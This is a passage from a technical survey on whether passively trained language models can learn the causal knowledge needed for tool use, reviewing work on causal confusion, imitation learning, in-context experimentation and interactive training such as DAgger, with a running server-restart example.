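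Zečević et al. describe this with a meta SCM, a structural causal model in which some variables are facts about other causal models. One variable might be whether restarts clear the memory, and another whether manuals say so. If restarts do clear the memory, that fact influences what people write, so the sentence "A restart clears the memory" is more common than its denial. A language model can learn to produce the sentence from its frequency alone, as a parrot might. Zečević et al. consider the language models of the time to be weak parrots even by this standard.

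Critics who raise this objection, unlike those who make the impossibility argument, accept that passive training supplies correct causal facts, but they dispute what a model can do with them. Reciting facts is enough to follow a handbook that recommends paging the technician, but not to reach an answer that appears in no text. Suppose that restarts cure 90% of faults caused by full memory, according to one web page, and 20% of those caused by failing disks, according to another, and a user mentions that the two causes are equally common at her company. A model that answers that a restart has a 55% chance of curing such a fault there has combined three facts from different places.

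Zečević et al. could reply that the model is reciting a pattern from the many similar calculations it has read. But by that standard, a student who applies a textbook formula is also reciting, so reciting is not necessarily a deficiency. The objection is stronger when a model fails as soon as a problem looks unfamiliar. Molak told Pearl that language models do much worse on causal questions about abstract variables than on questions about everyday objects. However, Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained only passively can apply strategies for experimenting to causal structures they have not seen before.

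### Copying the wrong cue

Recorded tool sessions can mislead a model even when every entry is accurate. If the experts in the sessions acted on information that the record omits, the model may fall into self-delusion, in which it treats its own actions as evidence about the missing information. Extra information in the record can also mislead the model, because it may learn to rely on details that correlate with the experts' actions but didn't cause them. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described this problem as *causal confusion* in 2019.

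"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. An imitator that learns from video showing the dashboard can predict the driver's braking by watching the light. When the imitator drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. An imitator that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road, so it drives better even though it has less information.

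De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in video games, among other tasks, by adding the player's previous action to the screen. They trained imitators that could rely on any subset of the available cues. The recordings were not enough to identify the right subset, so they found it by asking an expert or by letting the imitators play and watching their scores.

Tool sessions contain similar cues. Suppose engineers waiting for a server to start check its status every few seconds, and 95% of the recorded steps repeat the previous step. A model that always repeats its last action would predict 95% of these steps correctly, but in use it would keep checking the status forever.

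In 2020, Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor and Elias Bareinboim gave a criterion for deciding from the causal graph whether an imitator can match an expert who sees different information. In the restart example, an imitator cannot match the engineers because it does not know the severity. If the engineers write "The memory is full, so I'm restarting it", the text supplies both the missing information and the right cue. Passive training can therefore teach more when the actions are explained.

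### Impossibility claims from 2026

Several recent papers have revived the claim that language models lack access to causal knowledge. The most formal is *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026). It studies problems in which a model reads a list of correlations and independences among variables labeled only by letters and must judge a statement about the causal graph, such as whether A and B have a common effect.

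Their theorem concerns models whose judgments depend on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Suppose a right and a wrong answer to the same problem differ by only δ on this measure. The model's scores for the two can then differ by at most

Bκ√(2δ)

where B limits the size of the model's weights and κ the size of its internal representations. With B = 10 and κ = 1, the largest possible difference is 2 for δ = 0.02 and 0.2 for δ = 0.0002. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks with the square of the number of variables, so going from 6 variables to 24 would reduce the limit to a quarter. They apply this to fine-tuning, to training on preferences between answers, and to learning from examples in the context.

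The theorem applies only to "lazy" training, in which a network's parameters change so little that its measure of similarity stays roughly constant. A network that changes its representations during training can avoid this limit. More importantly for tool use, the problems contain only observational statements. Roy and Parbhoo argue that answers about the effects of interventions remain easy to tell apart, however similar the correlations are. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt that a model can learn from text that reports interventions.

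One of their examples also contains a mistake. They write that a chain, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, and a fork, V₁ ← V₂ → V₃, are not Markov equivalent, which would mean that they imply different independences. Both imply only that V₁ and V₃ are independent given V₂. No method could use correlations alone to distinguish them, so the example illustrates the causal hierarchy theorem rather than a weakness of language models.

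As a way out, Roy and Parbhoo propose a loop that leaves the language model unchanged:

1. The model suggests several candidate graphs.
2. A separate program picks the question that would best separate them, such as whether V₃ changes if someone sets V₁.
3. The model answers, and the program raises the probability of the graphs that agree with the answer.
4. The program repeats this until one graph is clearly ahead.

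The proof that this method works assumes that the model answers such questions correctly more than half the time. The method therefore relies on the kind of knowledge that, according to the impossibility argument, a language model cannot have. The assumption also cannot hold for the chain and the fork. The model gets the same correlations in both cases, so it must respond in the same way, but setting V₁ changes V₃ only in the chain. Its answers will therefore be right half the time on average.

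The experimental results are also hard to interpret. On an existing test with up to six variables, the loop raised the model GLM-5.1's score from 34.2 to 93.2 out of 100, but a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model had already reached 92.0 without a loop. On a new test with 7 to 24 variables, a smaller fine-tuned model fell to 35.1% accuracy on the largest graphs, while GLM-5.1 with the loop stayed at 79.8%. But every statement in this test is false, so a program that rejected everything would score 100%.

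Alaswad and colleagues contrast language models with world models, another name for action-effect models. They argue, without offering a theorem, that making the action an explicit input brings a world model closer to Pearl's interventions. They concede that a world model trained on observational data can also learn spurious relations. For example, a world model trained on the engineers' log would still predict an 83% probability of recovery after a restart.

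Their experiment even provides evidence that text can contain the causal knowledge an agent needs. They wrote the rules of a new game, FLUX, in ordinary language and turned them into a simulator. Agents trained in the simulator by reinforcement learning won about 79% of their games, compared with 11% for language models that played from the text. The comparison favored the trained agents, which had practiced and could see the exact state of the game. But the simulator was built from the written rules, so the text must have specified the effects of the players' actions. The language models' difficulty was in using those rules over a long game.

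Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a preprint from November by Randall Balestriero, Yann LeCun and Kerda Varaku, who imagine a boat that an unknown current pushes off course. They prove that a world model trained only on what actually happened cannot by itself answer the counterfactual question of where the boat would have ended up in the same current on another heading, however much data the model has. This is the gap between the second and third levels of Pearl's hierarchy, and choosing the boat's headings at random would not close it.

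Here too, an assumption can supply the missing information. If the current shifts the boat by the same amount whatever its heading, one can calculate the shift from the difference between the predicted and actual positions, then add it to the prediction for the other heading. Balestriero and colleagues combine observed outcomes with predictions in a similar way. According to Infobae, the share of the variation in counterfactual outcomes that their models predicted rose from 38–46% to 86–96% in four physical simulators, without any new training. A tool user doesn't need to answer counterfactual questions when it only has to choose its next action.

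### When a log and an experiment disagree

Even if a text contains interventional evidence, a model may not use it. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) tested this with small transformers trained from scratch on artificial causal models. In each example, the network saw four records from one causal model and had to predict the value Y would take if X were set to a given value. In the 50 test cases, a hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X raised Y. Three networks learned from the correct results of interventions, but the kinds of records they saw differed between networks.

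| Records in the context | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observations, two interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four interventions | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The causal hierarchy theorem helps explain the top row. Four observations do not determine the effect of X, so a network can only answer according to what was usual in its training. It is therefore unsurprising that raising the share of interventional examples in training from 0 to 100% did not make such a network's answers more reliable. The records are noisy, so about four errors in the bottom row would be expected by chance.

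The network with mixed records is more worrying because it often followed the correlation despite having useful evidence. Giving it four interventions instead of two, while keeping the observations, did not solve the problem. When Xun deleted the observations, the same network got the direction right in 7 of 9 cases. It had learned to use interventions, but the observations kept it from doing so. A network with 0.93 billion parameters still got the direction wrong in 31.8% of cases with mixed records, compared with 6% with interventions alone.

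These networks read strings of numbers with a vocabulary of 41 symbols, so they may be poor evidence about a large language model, which can read that an engineer tossed a coin. But the experiment suggests a risk for tool use. If a model has both the 83% figure from the company's log and a report that 11 of 20 randomly chosen restarts worked, it should trust the report. A model that behaved like Xun's networks might follow the log instead, and removing the log from its context could help more than adding results from further experiments.

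## Learning from recorded experiments to run new ones

Xun's networks could use only the records they were given, but a tool user can run its own tests. If it has learned how to find out what a tool does, it may not need to know in advance. Lampinen and colleagues asked whether an agent could "learn to be a scientist by only reading a textbook" about earlier experiments, and then investigate systems the textbook does not cover.

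### Testing each variable, then acting

Their argument divides a task into two stages. In the experimentation stage, the agent sets each variable of an unfamiliar system in turn and observes the others. In the exploitation stage, it uses the results to pursue a goal. A learner can copy the experimentation stage from records of an expert, because the expert tests the variables the same way in every system. The exploitation stage is harder to copy because the right action depends on the results. But the learner has those results in its input, so it can in principle learn which action suits which results.

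Suppose a system has three variables, A, B and C, which all stay at 0 until someone sets one of them. Each unit of A raises B by 2, and each unit of B lowers C by 1. There is no random noise. An agent that knows none of this can set one variable at a time to a value between −1 and 1. Its goal will be to make C as high as possible. It starts with three tests.

| Test | A | B | C | What the test reveals |
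| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | A raises B and lowers C |
| Set B to 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | B lowers C and does not affect A |
| Set C to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | C affects neither A nor B |

The second test shows that C falls by 1 for each unit of B. In the first test B rose to 2, which accounts for the whole fall of C to −2, so A affects C only through B. The agent can now work out the results of actions it has never tried. Setting C to 1 gives C = 1, and so does setting B to −1. Setting A to −1 lowers B to −2, which gives C = 2. This is the best action because the agent can lower B further by changing A than by setting B directly.

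The argument makes several assumptions:

- The system has a limited number of variables and no causal loops, and the agent can see and set all of them.
- The effects of different causes add up. If variables interact, the agent must also test combinations, and 20 variables form 190 pairs.
- The training records show an expert who tested many different systems and then acted on the results.
- The agent can intervene when it is in use, even though it could not do so during training.

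Copying works under these assumptions because the expert, unlike the engineers in the restart example, has no private information. It starts with as little information about the causal graph as the learner, and the record contains every result it relies on. In the terms of *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there are no unobserved confounders, so behavioural cloning can match the expert's performance. Lampinen and colleagues present their work as a complement to Ortega and colleagues' warnings about self-delusion because it identifies cases in which demonstrations are enough.

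### Five variables and a missing link

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a neural network will learn in practice what is possible in principle, using systems of five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal graph, with some random noise and effects of up to 2 units, positive or negative, per unit of the cause. The agent had five steps for experiments and then, according to the slides of a July 2023 talk on the work, two attempts to make a particular variable as high as possible. At each step it could set one variable to either −4 or 4, so it had ten possible actions.

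The agent was a small transformer that learned by behavioural cloning from an expert program, which tested every variable once and then took the best action. The training graphs had 1,277 possible structures, and D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly. The agent then acted in graphs where the strongest influence on E ran through D. In some of these, D was the best variable to set, and in others it lay between the best variable and E.

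This is a difficult test because the network had a separate input and separate actions for each variable. Nothing in its design indicated that D works like the others, so it could have learned that setting D never helps to raise E. Yet it earned close to the highest possible reward in both conditions.

Simpler rules can also earn some reward, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with four baselines.

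| Baseline | How it chooses an action | When it goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value | Repeats the test in which the goal variable was highest | In the three-variable system, it sets C to 1 and misses C = 2 |
| Change | Repeats the test that changed the goal variable most, with the sign reversed if the change was downward | When raising and lowering a variable have effects of different sizes |
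| Total correlation | Fits a line between each variable and the goal, and sets the variable with the steepest line | When a confounder produces the correlation |
| Partial correlation | Does the same while holding the other variables constant | In the three-variable system, A seems useless once B is held constant |

The change rule's weakness matters here because the systems shrank negative values to a fifth of their size. Suppose the goal variable falls by 1.5 for each unit of X and rises by 1.25 for each unit of Y. Testing X = 4 gives −6, which shrinks to −1.2, while testing Y = 4 gives 5, so the change rule chooses Y = 4. But X = −4 would give 6, and an agent that has learned about the shrinking can infer this from the −1.2.

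The agent's actions matched the expert's significantly better than they matched any baseline's. In simpler systems without the shrinking, the baselines came closer to the expert, but the agent still matched the expert somewhat better. Agents trained only on these systems also earned more than 75% of the best possible reward when tested on systems with the shrinking.

The result depended on varied training data. Agents trained on 428 graph structures instead of 1,277 did worse on the new graphs. Those trained on 195 did poorly and showed signs of overfitting, meaning they had learned details of the training graphs that did not carry over. A record of many experiments on a few similar systems may therefore teach little about how to investigate a different one.

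Critics such as Willig had argued that language models only recite causal facts from their data and that nobody should expect them to generalise. The experiment is a counterexample for passive training in general, because the records never showed D affecting E. But the only evidence is the agents' choices. The researchers did not ask the agents for a causal graph, train them to produce one, or look for one inside the network.

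### Why the agent must still experiment

Passive training taught the agents a strategy for finding out a system's graph, but they needed to experiment in each new system to use it. Lampinen and colleagues trained and tested one set of agents without the five experimental steps. Another set had five steps in which they could watch the system run but could not intervene. The agents that watched did better than those without the steps, but both sets did much worse than the agents that could intervene, even on graphs of the kind they had trained on.

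Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, had found a similar difference in agents with interactive training. They gave no demonstrations. Their network learned from rewards as follows:

1. The system had five variables, and the agent could see four of them. The hidden one could be a confounder.
2. In four steps, the agent chose variables to set to 5 and saw the results.
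3. The environment then set a randomly chosen variable to −5.
4. The agent chose the variable it expected to be highest, and its reward was that variable's value.

After training, the agent faced 408 graphs whose structure it had never seen. The researchers compared this agent, which could intervene by setting a variable to 5, with one that could only observe a case in which the variable happened to be 5. Overall, the agent that could intervene did only marginally better (p = 0.06, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time). It had a clear advantage when the variable set to −5 shared a hidden cause with others (p = 0.00001).

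The agent that could only observe still earned more reward than the best possible strategy based on correlations alone. This does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because all the causal graphs came from a narrow family. Every effect was −1, 0 or 1 per unit, and every variable had the same amount of noise. An agent can learn these regularities over many episodes and use them as causal assumptions.

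Dasgupta and colleagues also found that agents did better when they chose their own tests than when the tests were random. Their agents learned what to test from rewards alone, whereas the agents of Lampinen and colleagues copied a good testing strategy from an expert. Agents can therefore learn such a strategy with or without interactive training.

A language model may benefit from making its own tests even when someone else's results are available. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o investigate three types of unknown system. The model did better when it made interventions itself than when it was given a record of them, which the paper attributes partly to the chance to revise its hypothesis after each result. But the record left out the written analysis that accompanied the original interventions, and its absence may explain some of the difference.

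### Choosing what to test

Testing every variable is impractical when there are many. In a further experiment, Lampinen and colleagues used ten variables, of which only five mattered in each episode. A signal in the agent's input marked those five, and the expert tested only them. The researchers withheld some sets of five and some causal links from training.

The agents soon learned to test each marked variable once and leave the others alone, even when the combination of marked variables was new to them. They then used the results to reach the goal. The correlational baselines did very badly because, with only a few observations and five irrelevant variables, at least one of these variables often correlated with the goal by chance. The irrelevant variables also tended to vary less, which made their fitted lines steeper and their effects seem larger than those of the relevant variables.

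The agents did not have to work out which variables were relevant. Scientists use their knowledge of a field to do this, and a language model might use what it has read. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues for using a pretrained language model to choose experiments because scientific writing gives it expectations about how the effects of an intervention will spread through a system, whereas a network trained from scratch on one system has to learn these from experience. At each step, the model writes four candidate interventions, such as "do(X2 = 1.3)". It then trains on preferences between candidates, so the method combines knowledge from passive training with interactive training.

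### Explanations and confounded records

Lampinen and colleagues next used a simulated room that the agent saw as an image, with objects that differed in color, shape and texture. In each episode one of these dimensions was correct, and the agent got a reward for picking up an object that was unique in that dimension. The agent could not see which dimension was correct.

The agent had a magic wand that could change one feature of an object. For example, the agent could make one object a different shape from the rest and then pick it up. A reward meant that shape was the correct dimension. After three trials, the agent lost the wand and entered a room where each object was unique in a different way, so it had to rely on what it had learned.

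Agents trained on an expert's recorded episodes succeeded with new combinations of features. They also succeeded in a harder arrangement, in which the object the agent had changed was never the right one to pick up. For instance, if two objects are red and the agent turns one blue, the other may become the only red object. The training records contained this difficulty in at most two of the three dimensions, but the agents handled it in all three.

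During training, the agents also had to predict short explanations, for example that shape was the correct dimension and the object was the only square one. Agents without this extra task learned much less effectively, although they saw the same expert actions. Lampinen and colleagues note in their slides that explanations made a bigger difference in earlier work with reinforcement learning, presumably because watching an expert already gives agents some of the same information.

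Explanations can also settle a question that the rest of the data leaves open. In another experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in color, shape and texture at once, so neither the rewards nor the expert's actions showed which dimension mattered. Each agent learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one dimension, such as shape. In a test where each dimension favored a different object, the agents nearly always chose the object favored by the dimension in their explanations.

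Such explanations are a possible remedy for confounding in text, where people often say why something worked. But every group had the same rewards, so the explanations alone determined what the agents learned to look for. False explanations would presumably have guided their learning just as effectively. Suppose a company's engineers always restart a server and empty its cache together, and write that emptying the cache fixed the fault. If the restart actually fixed it, a model trained on their notes would learn to use the wrong tool. According to the slides, explanations overcome confounding only if they are present and accurate, which is far from guaranteed on the internet.

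### Four examples for a language model

To test a language model, Lampinen and colleagues turned the task into text and gave it to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They chose Chinchilla because it was trained only to predict text. The slides contrast it with ChatGPT and Bard, and describe the game as hopefully too odd to appear in the training data.

A game went as follows:

1. The text described three identical objects, such as white striped squares.
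2. The model chose one object and a dimension in which to change it. The researchers took whichever option the model considered most probable as the next words.
3. The program added the changed feature to the text and stated whether choosing that object brought a reward.
4. The model wrote an explanation of the result.
5. After three such trials, the text described three objects, each unique in one dimension. The model wrote out its reasoning and chose one.

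This closely resembles a tool-call loop. The model had only four complete example games in its context. The correct dimension in those games was always one of two, such as color or shape, but in the test game it was the third.

Chinchilla could solve these games only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and it did so most reliably with both. Without them, the model had some success with the dimensions that had been correct in the examples, but did not apply the strategy to the third dimension. When the researchers added an unexpected fourth object to the last choice, the model still scored far above the 25% expected from guessing.

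Chinchilla's performance depended on the examples it was given. For each condition, the researchers generated ten sets of four example games and kept the set that gave the best results on 20 practice games, none of which used the withheld dimension. In the main experiment, the expert always tested color, then shape, then texture. When the expert instead stopped testing new dimensions as soon as it found the correct one, Chinchilla did drastically worse with texture withheld. In that case, the examples never showed a test of texture or more than one failed test in a game. Chinchilla could apply a demonstrated procedure to a new case, but it struggled when the examples left out part of it.

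One could describe what Chinchilla learned as a rule: "Try each dimension, then pick the object that is unique in the dimension that brought a reward." Peacocke would not count this as a grasp of causality, since following the rule doesn't require understanding why a dimension brings a reward. But because the rule names no particular dimension, it can give a model egocentric knowledge of a new system, which a list of facts about familiar systems cannot do.

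### Why cloning failed with the blicket detector

Earlier evidence looked much worse for behavioural cloning. Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, used a simulated blicket detector, a machine that psychologists use to study causal learning in children. It lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on it, and some detectors need two blickets rather than one. An agent could try combinations of objects without limit before taking a quiz on which ones were blickets. It gained a point for each blicket it identified and lost one for each mistake, with a perfect score of 3.

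The researchers compared a simple cloning network with a decision transformer, which also learns from records but chooses the actions it predicts will bring the most reward. The table shows both models' average scores after training on records of random behavior. In some records, the agent had to explore for a certain number of steps before it could enter the quiz.

| Forced exploration | Behavioural cloning | Decision transformer |
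| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 5 steps | −0.16 | 2.06 |
| 10 steps | 0.14 | 2.16 |
| 15 steps | 0.04 | 2.37 |

Cloning failed for reasons that did not apply to Lampinen and colleagues. The cloning network chose each action from its current observation alone, so it could not use the results of earlier tests. Kosoy and colleagues point out that the same observation may call for different actions with different detectors. The network also learned from poor demonstrations, which came from random agents or from reinforcement learning agents that often explored too little. A network that copies random quiz answers should score about as well as one that guesses.

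The decision transformer's scores show that a passive learner can do well if it has a memory and the records contain enough exploration. In the blicket task, an agent acting at random had a 50% chance of entering the quiz at each step, so it would have done so within three steps 87.5% of the time. In the later experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the environment fixed the number of experiments, so the agents never had to decide whether they knew enough to stop. This is a weakness because a tool user has to make that decision constantly.

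### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

More recent work extends parts of this result without repeating the original experiments. *Transformers as Bayesian In-Context Experimenters* (2026) applies the idea to trials that compare a treatment with no treatment. A teacher program uses the results so far to calculate what probability the next participant should have of getting the treatment. The target is Neyman allocation, which puts more participants in the group with more variable results. For example, if results vary three times as much with the treatment as without it, three quarters of the participants should get it.

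A transformer learned to imitate the teacher from recorded trials, then ran new trials by itself and closely reproduced the teacher's decisions, including their step-by-step fluctuations. The paper also proves that the imitation is accurate to within certain errors, and that the transformer need not carry out the teacher's calculation explicitly. This adds mathematical support for the claim that a model can copy an experimental strategy, but only when the experimenter's one decision is how likely the next participant is to get the treatment.

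*Behavioral Exploration* (2025) slightly changed the training objective of behavioral cloning so that a robot would try different behaviors that appear in its demonstrations. This worked better than both standard cloning and exploration methods based on reinforcement learning, and it also worked on a real robot. However, the method explores only behaviors in the demonstrations, and the paper leaves open how to go beyond them and whether the same training would help language models.

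Records of expert behavior may lack the variation that a learner needs. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, studied this with groups of simulated agents whose intentions were hidden. Ghosh replaced the expert's action with a random one with probability σ. Models trained on records with more random actions predicted the effects of actions more accurately, and their error under adversarial behavior fell by up to a factor of 100. Ghosh's theoretical limit on the error is proportional to 1/√σ, so quadrupling σ halves the limit.

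The restart log shows why this helps. If the engineers decide by coin toss in a share σ of cases and by severity in the rest, the log shows recovery after 83 − 28σ percent of restarts. This gives the misleading 83% with no coin tosses, 69% if they toss a coin half the time, and the correct 55% if they always do. Across 1,240 trained models, Ghosh also found that models with more accurate causal graphs predicted better only because more randomised data improved both the graphs and the predictions. When the data were equally randomised, a model without a graph predicted equally well, except when it could see only part of the environment or faced a new layout.

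*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) reports a related problem for agents that learn to predict the effects of actions from another agent's records. The records cover too few situations, so the agents end up in ones where their predictions are wrong. One remedy it proposes is to train on records of exploration, which are much like the experiments in Lampinen and colleagues' data.

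### From five variables to real tools

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that their results may help explain why passively trained models succeed with tools, but they did not test this. The main limits they list are that the graphs were small and had no loops, the agents' inputs and actions fitted the task exactly, and there were few possible experiments. The agents in the five-variable experiments chose among ten actions, while a model with command-line access can write any command.

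The experiments also carried no penalty and could be repeated. Each test started from fresh values, so one test did not affect the next. A programmer who reruns a test on a clean copy of the code after every edit works under similar conditions, but someone debugging a live server does not, because a restart may clear the memory and so change the fault that the next test was meant to investigate. Similarly, a model that tests a delete command on the only copy of a file cannot run any more tests on that file.

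Experiments can still be worthwhile when each one has a downside. Suppose the model in the restart example has copied the strategy of testing a tool before relying on it, and restarts the server after 20 randomly chosen faults. About 11 restarts should work. The technician would fix 14 of these faults on average, so the trial leaves about three more faults unfixed. With a probability of 87%, fewer than 14 restarts will work and the model will correctly decide to page the technician from then on. It does not need to know the severity of any fault, and it can avoid being misled by the 83% in its training data if it relies on its own results instead.

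However, the model would have to remember those results. Lampinen and colleagues' agents had enough memory for a whole episode, but 20 server faults may be spread over several months and many conversations. Each conversation would start without the earlier results unless the application stored them and put them in the context.

Suitable demonstrations may also be rarer outside the experiments. An expert who already knows a tool has no reason to test it, so a recorded session may show only the exploitation stage. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) says that supervised fine-tuning on expert data "generalizes poorly", and the missing tests may be one reason. Lampinen and colleagues point to scientific articles and accounts of debugging as better material. But the people who wrote these often left out their reasons for choosing a test, so a model that copies their choices risks self-delusion.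 The expert program avoided this problem by testing variables in an order unrelated to the graph.

Training text also includes the work of both good and bad experimenters, which can make a model less likely to experiment. Suppose engineers who guess at a repair succeed half the time. Others run a diagnostic program first. One in five of them understands the output and always succeeds, while the rest misread it and succeed 30% of the time, so the group as a whole succeeds 44% of the time. A model that chooses whichever first step is most often followed by success will guess, even if it could have understood the diagnostic perfectly. Douglas and colleagues call this problem *predictor-policy incoherence*, in which the model chooses an action as though someone less capable were going to take the next one.

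The success of today's tool-using models cannot show how much of this difficulty passive training overcomes by itself. Lampinen and colleagues noted in 2023 that many applications of language models also involved interactive fine-tuning, which they expected to produce more robust causal strategies than passive training alone.

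## What interactive training adds

Most current tool-using models started with passive pretraining, and many later learned from recorded tool sessions, the results of their own calls, or both. To find out what each kind of training contributes, researchers have to train copies of the same model differently and compare them.

### From prompts to rewards

In 2022, passive pretraining and a good prompt were enough for some tool use. The method in *ReAct* (2022) puts a few examples in the prompt, each alternating between written reasoning, actions and their results. The model continues the pattern on a new task, and its parameters don't change. The paper also proposes adding reinforcement learning.

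This skill may have been shallow. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the method's success at simulated household tasks to how closely the examples resembled the task. Trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could affect the results.

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model produce its own training examples for using five tools, including a calculator and a search engine. The model was GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters.

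1. The model sees a few sample calls and proposes calls at various points in ordinary web text. If a text says that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, the model might propose calculating 400 / 1400 just before "29%".
2. A program runs the proposed calls.
3. The researchers measure the model's loss on the next few tokens without the call, with the call but no result, and with the call and its result.
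4. They keep the call only if the result makes the loss lower, by some minimum amount, than in the better of the other two conditions.
5. The model trains on the same web text with the remaining calls inserted.

If the model gives "29%" a probability of 0.05 without the calculator's result and 0.8 with it, the result lowers the loss on "29%" from 3.00 to 0.22. The condition without a result is a useful control because the wording of a call can itself be a hint. For example, a question about the other name for Coca-Cola makes "Coke" more likely even without an answer.

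The resulting model solved 40.4% of the problems in one mathematics test. It solved 14.8% when it could not make calls, and GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger, solved 14.0%. This training was not entirely passive, because the model's own calls determined part of the data. But the model learned only which results make existing text easier to predict. Its training data had no examples of one call using another's result, and the model could not rephrase a search that had failed.

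Sources from 2025 and 2026 differ on which training method now dominates. According to *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, most current agents rely on supervised fine-tuning on expert data, partly because many websites give no reliable sign of whether an action succeeded. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models when and how to call tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls reinforcement learning the "method of choice" for agents. Descriptions of commercial models may omit the training methods, so the clearest evidence comes from small open models.

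### How errors grow over a chain of calls

A model that imitates an expert's recorded sessions learns what to do in situations the expert reached. A mistake can lead it into a situation the records don't cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of an error at each step until it makes its first one. The table compares a model that gets every later step wrong with one that recovers immediately.

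| Steps | Chance of no error | Average number of wrong steps without recovery | Average number with immediate recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 61% | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 37.2 | 1.0 |

Without recovery, a chain ten times as long has about 70 times as many wrong steps. Real agents fall between the two columns. A model that could repair nine out of ten mistakes would complete 100 steps with no unrepaired mistakes 90% of the time, instead of the 37% for a model that could repair none.

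Repairing the damage may not return the model to a familiar situation. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) points out that a model bases its next action on the whole session history. Even if a coding agent restores the files it broke, its mistaken reasoning and calls are still in the context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* estimates that agents' own earlier errors contributed in this way to about 20% of failures on one agent test, 33% on another and 48% on a third. The researchers made these estimates by hand and caution that judging individual steps is subjective.

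In 2011, Stéphane Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which a student acts and a teacher states what it would have done in each situation the student reaches. This resembles the counterfactual teaching of Ortega and colleagues. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies DAgger to programming agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The student and the teacher take turns within a session, and the student then trains on the teacher's choices. The paper reports consistent gains on programming tasks excluded from training.

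The 2025 paper on expert corrections uses a variant that needs fewer resources. The student starts a session, and a stronger model takes over at a random turn without being told that another model took the earlier steps. The student then trains on examples of how to continue from its own mistakes. According to *LLM4Cov* (2026), earlier research on web agents also stressed the importance of training on situations that the student creates.

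DAgger needs no rewards, so a student can benefit from its own sessions without them. The training with expert corrections used rewards to select the sessions the student would learn from. Both methods require a teacher that knows what to do in the situations the student reaches.

### Trying the actions the expert did not take

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* describes a way for models to learn from their own actions with neither rewards nor a teacher on call. For each situation in an expert's records, the researchers had the model try other actions and recorded what happened next. They used the results in two ways:

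- *Implicit world modeling* trains the model to predict the result of each action, then to imitate the expert. This builds an action-effect model into the same parameters that choose the actions.
- *Self-reflection* has the model compare the results and explain why the expert's action was better. The model then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action.

In one customer-service example, the model called `find_user_id_by_name_and_zip`, but the real tool's name did not contain "and", so the system returned a message that the action was unknown. Records of successful sessions would rarely include such a mistake, so a model trained only on them would have little chance to learn that a plausible invented name fails.

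In tests of three small models across eight environments, both methods improved on imitation alone in every case. Here are some of the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Imitation | Implicit world modeling | Self-reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Customer service (Tau-Bench) | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
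| Multi-step function calls (BFCLv3) | 16.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |

The gains appear to come from seeing the results of the alternative actions. When the model wrote explanations of the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results, its success rate fell to 25.0% on WebShop and 74.2% on ALFWorld. Training it to prefer the expert's action to the alternatives, again without the results, gave success rates of 53.1% and 82.8%. These were higher than with imitation but lower than with learning from the results, and the training was unstable.

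The benefit was less clear when tools changed. In one version of the function-call test, a function that the model needs is missing at first. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 8.0% of these tasks before any training on tools, 1.3% after imitation, 4.0% after implicit world modeling and 0% after self-reflection. Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.0%, 5.3%, 10.7% and 2.7%, in the same order. Scores move in steps of about 1.3 points, so these differences amount to only a few tasks, but they are little evidence that the training reliably taught models to cope with a missing tool.

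Each trial also began in a situation from the expert's records and lasted for only one action. The models therefore saw the immediate result of a mistake, but not where it would have led ten steps later.

A model's own trials can also remove confounding, but only if the expert's hidden reasons don't determine which trials the model makes. In the restart example, a simulator could try a restart on each of the 500 faults that the engineers repaired by hand. Most of these faults are severe, so only 27% of the restarts would work. A model trained only on these trials would underestimate the success rate by about as much as the log's 83% overestimates it. The data for implicit world modeling also include the expert's own actions, and combining the two groups of faults gives the correct 55%. Or the model can try restarts on new faults without knowing their severity, which gives 55% directly.

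### Rewards with and without demonstrations

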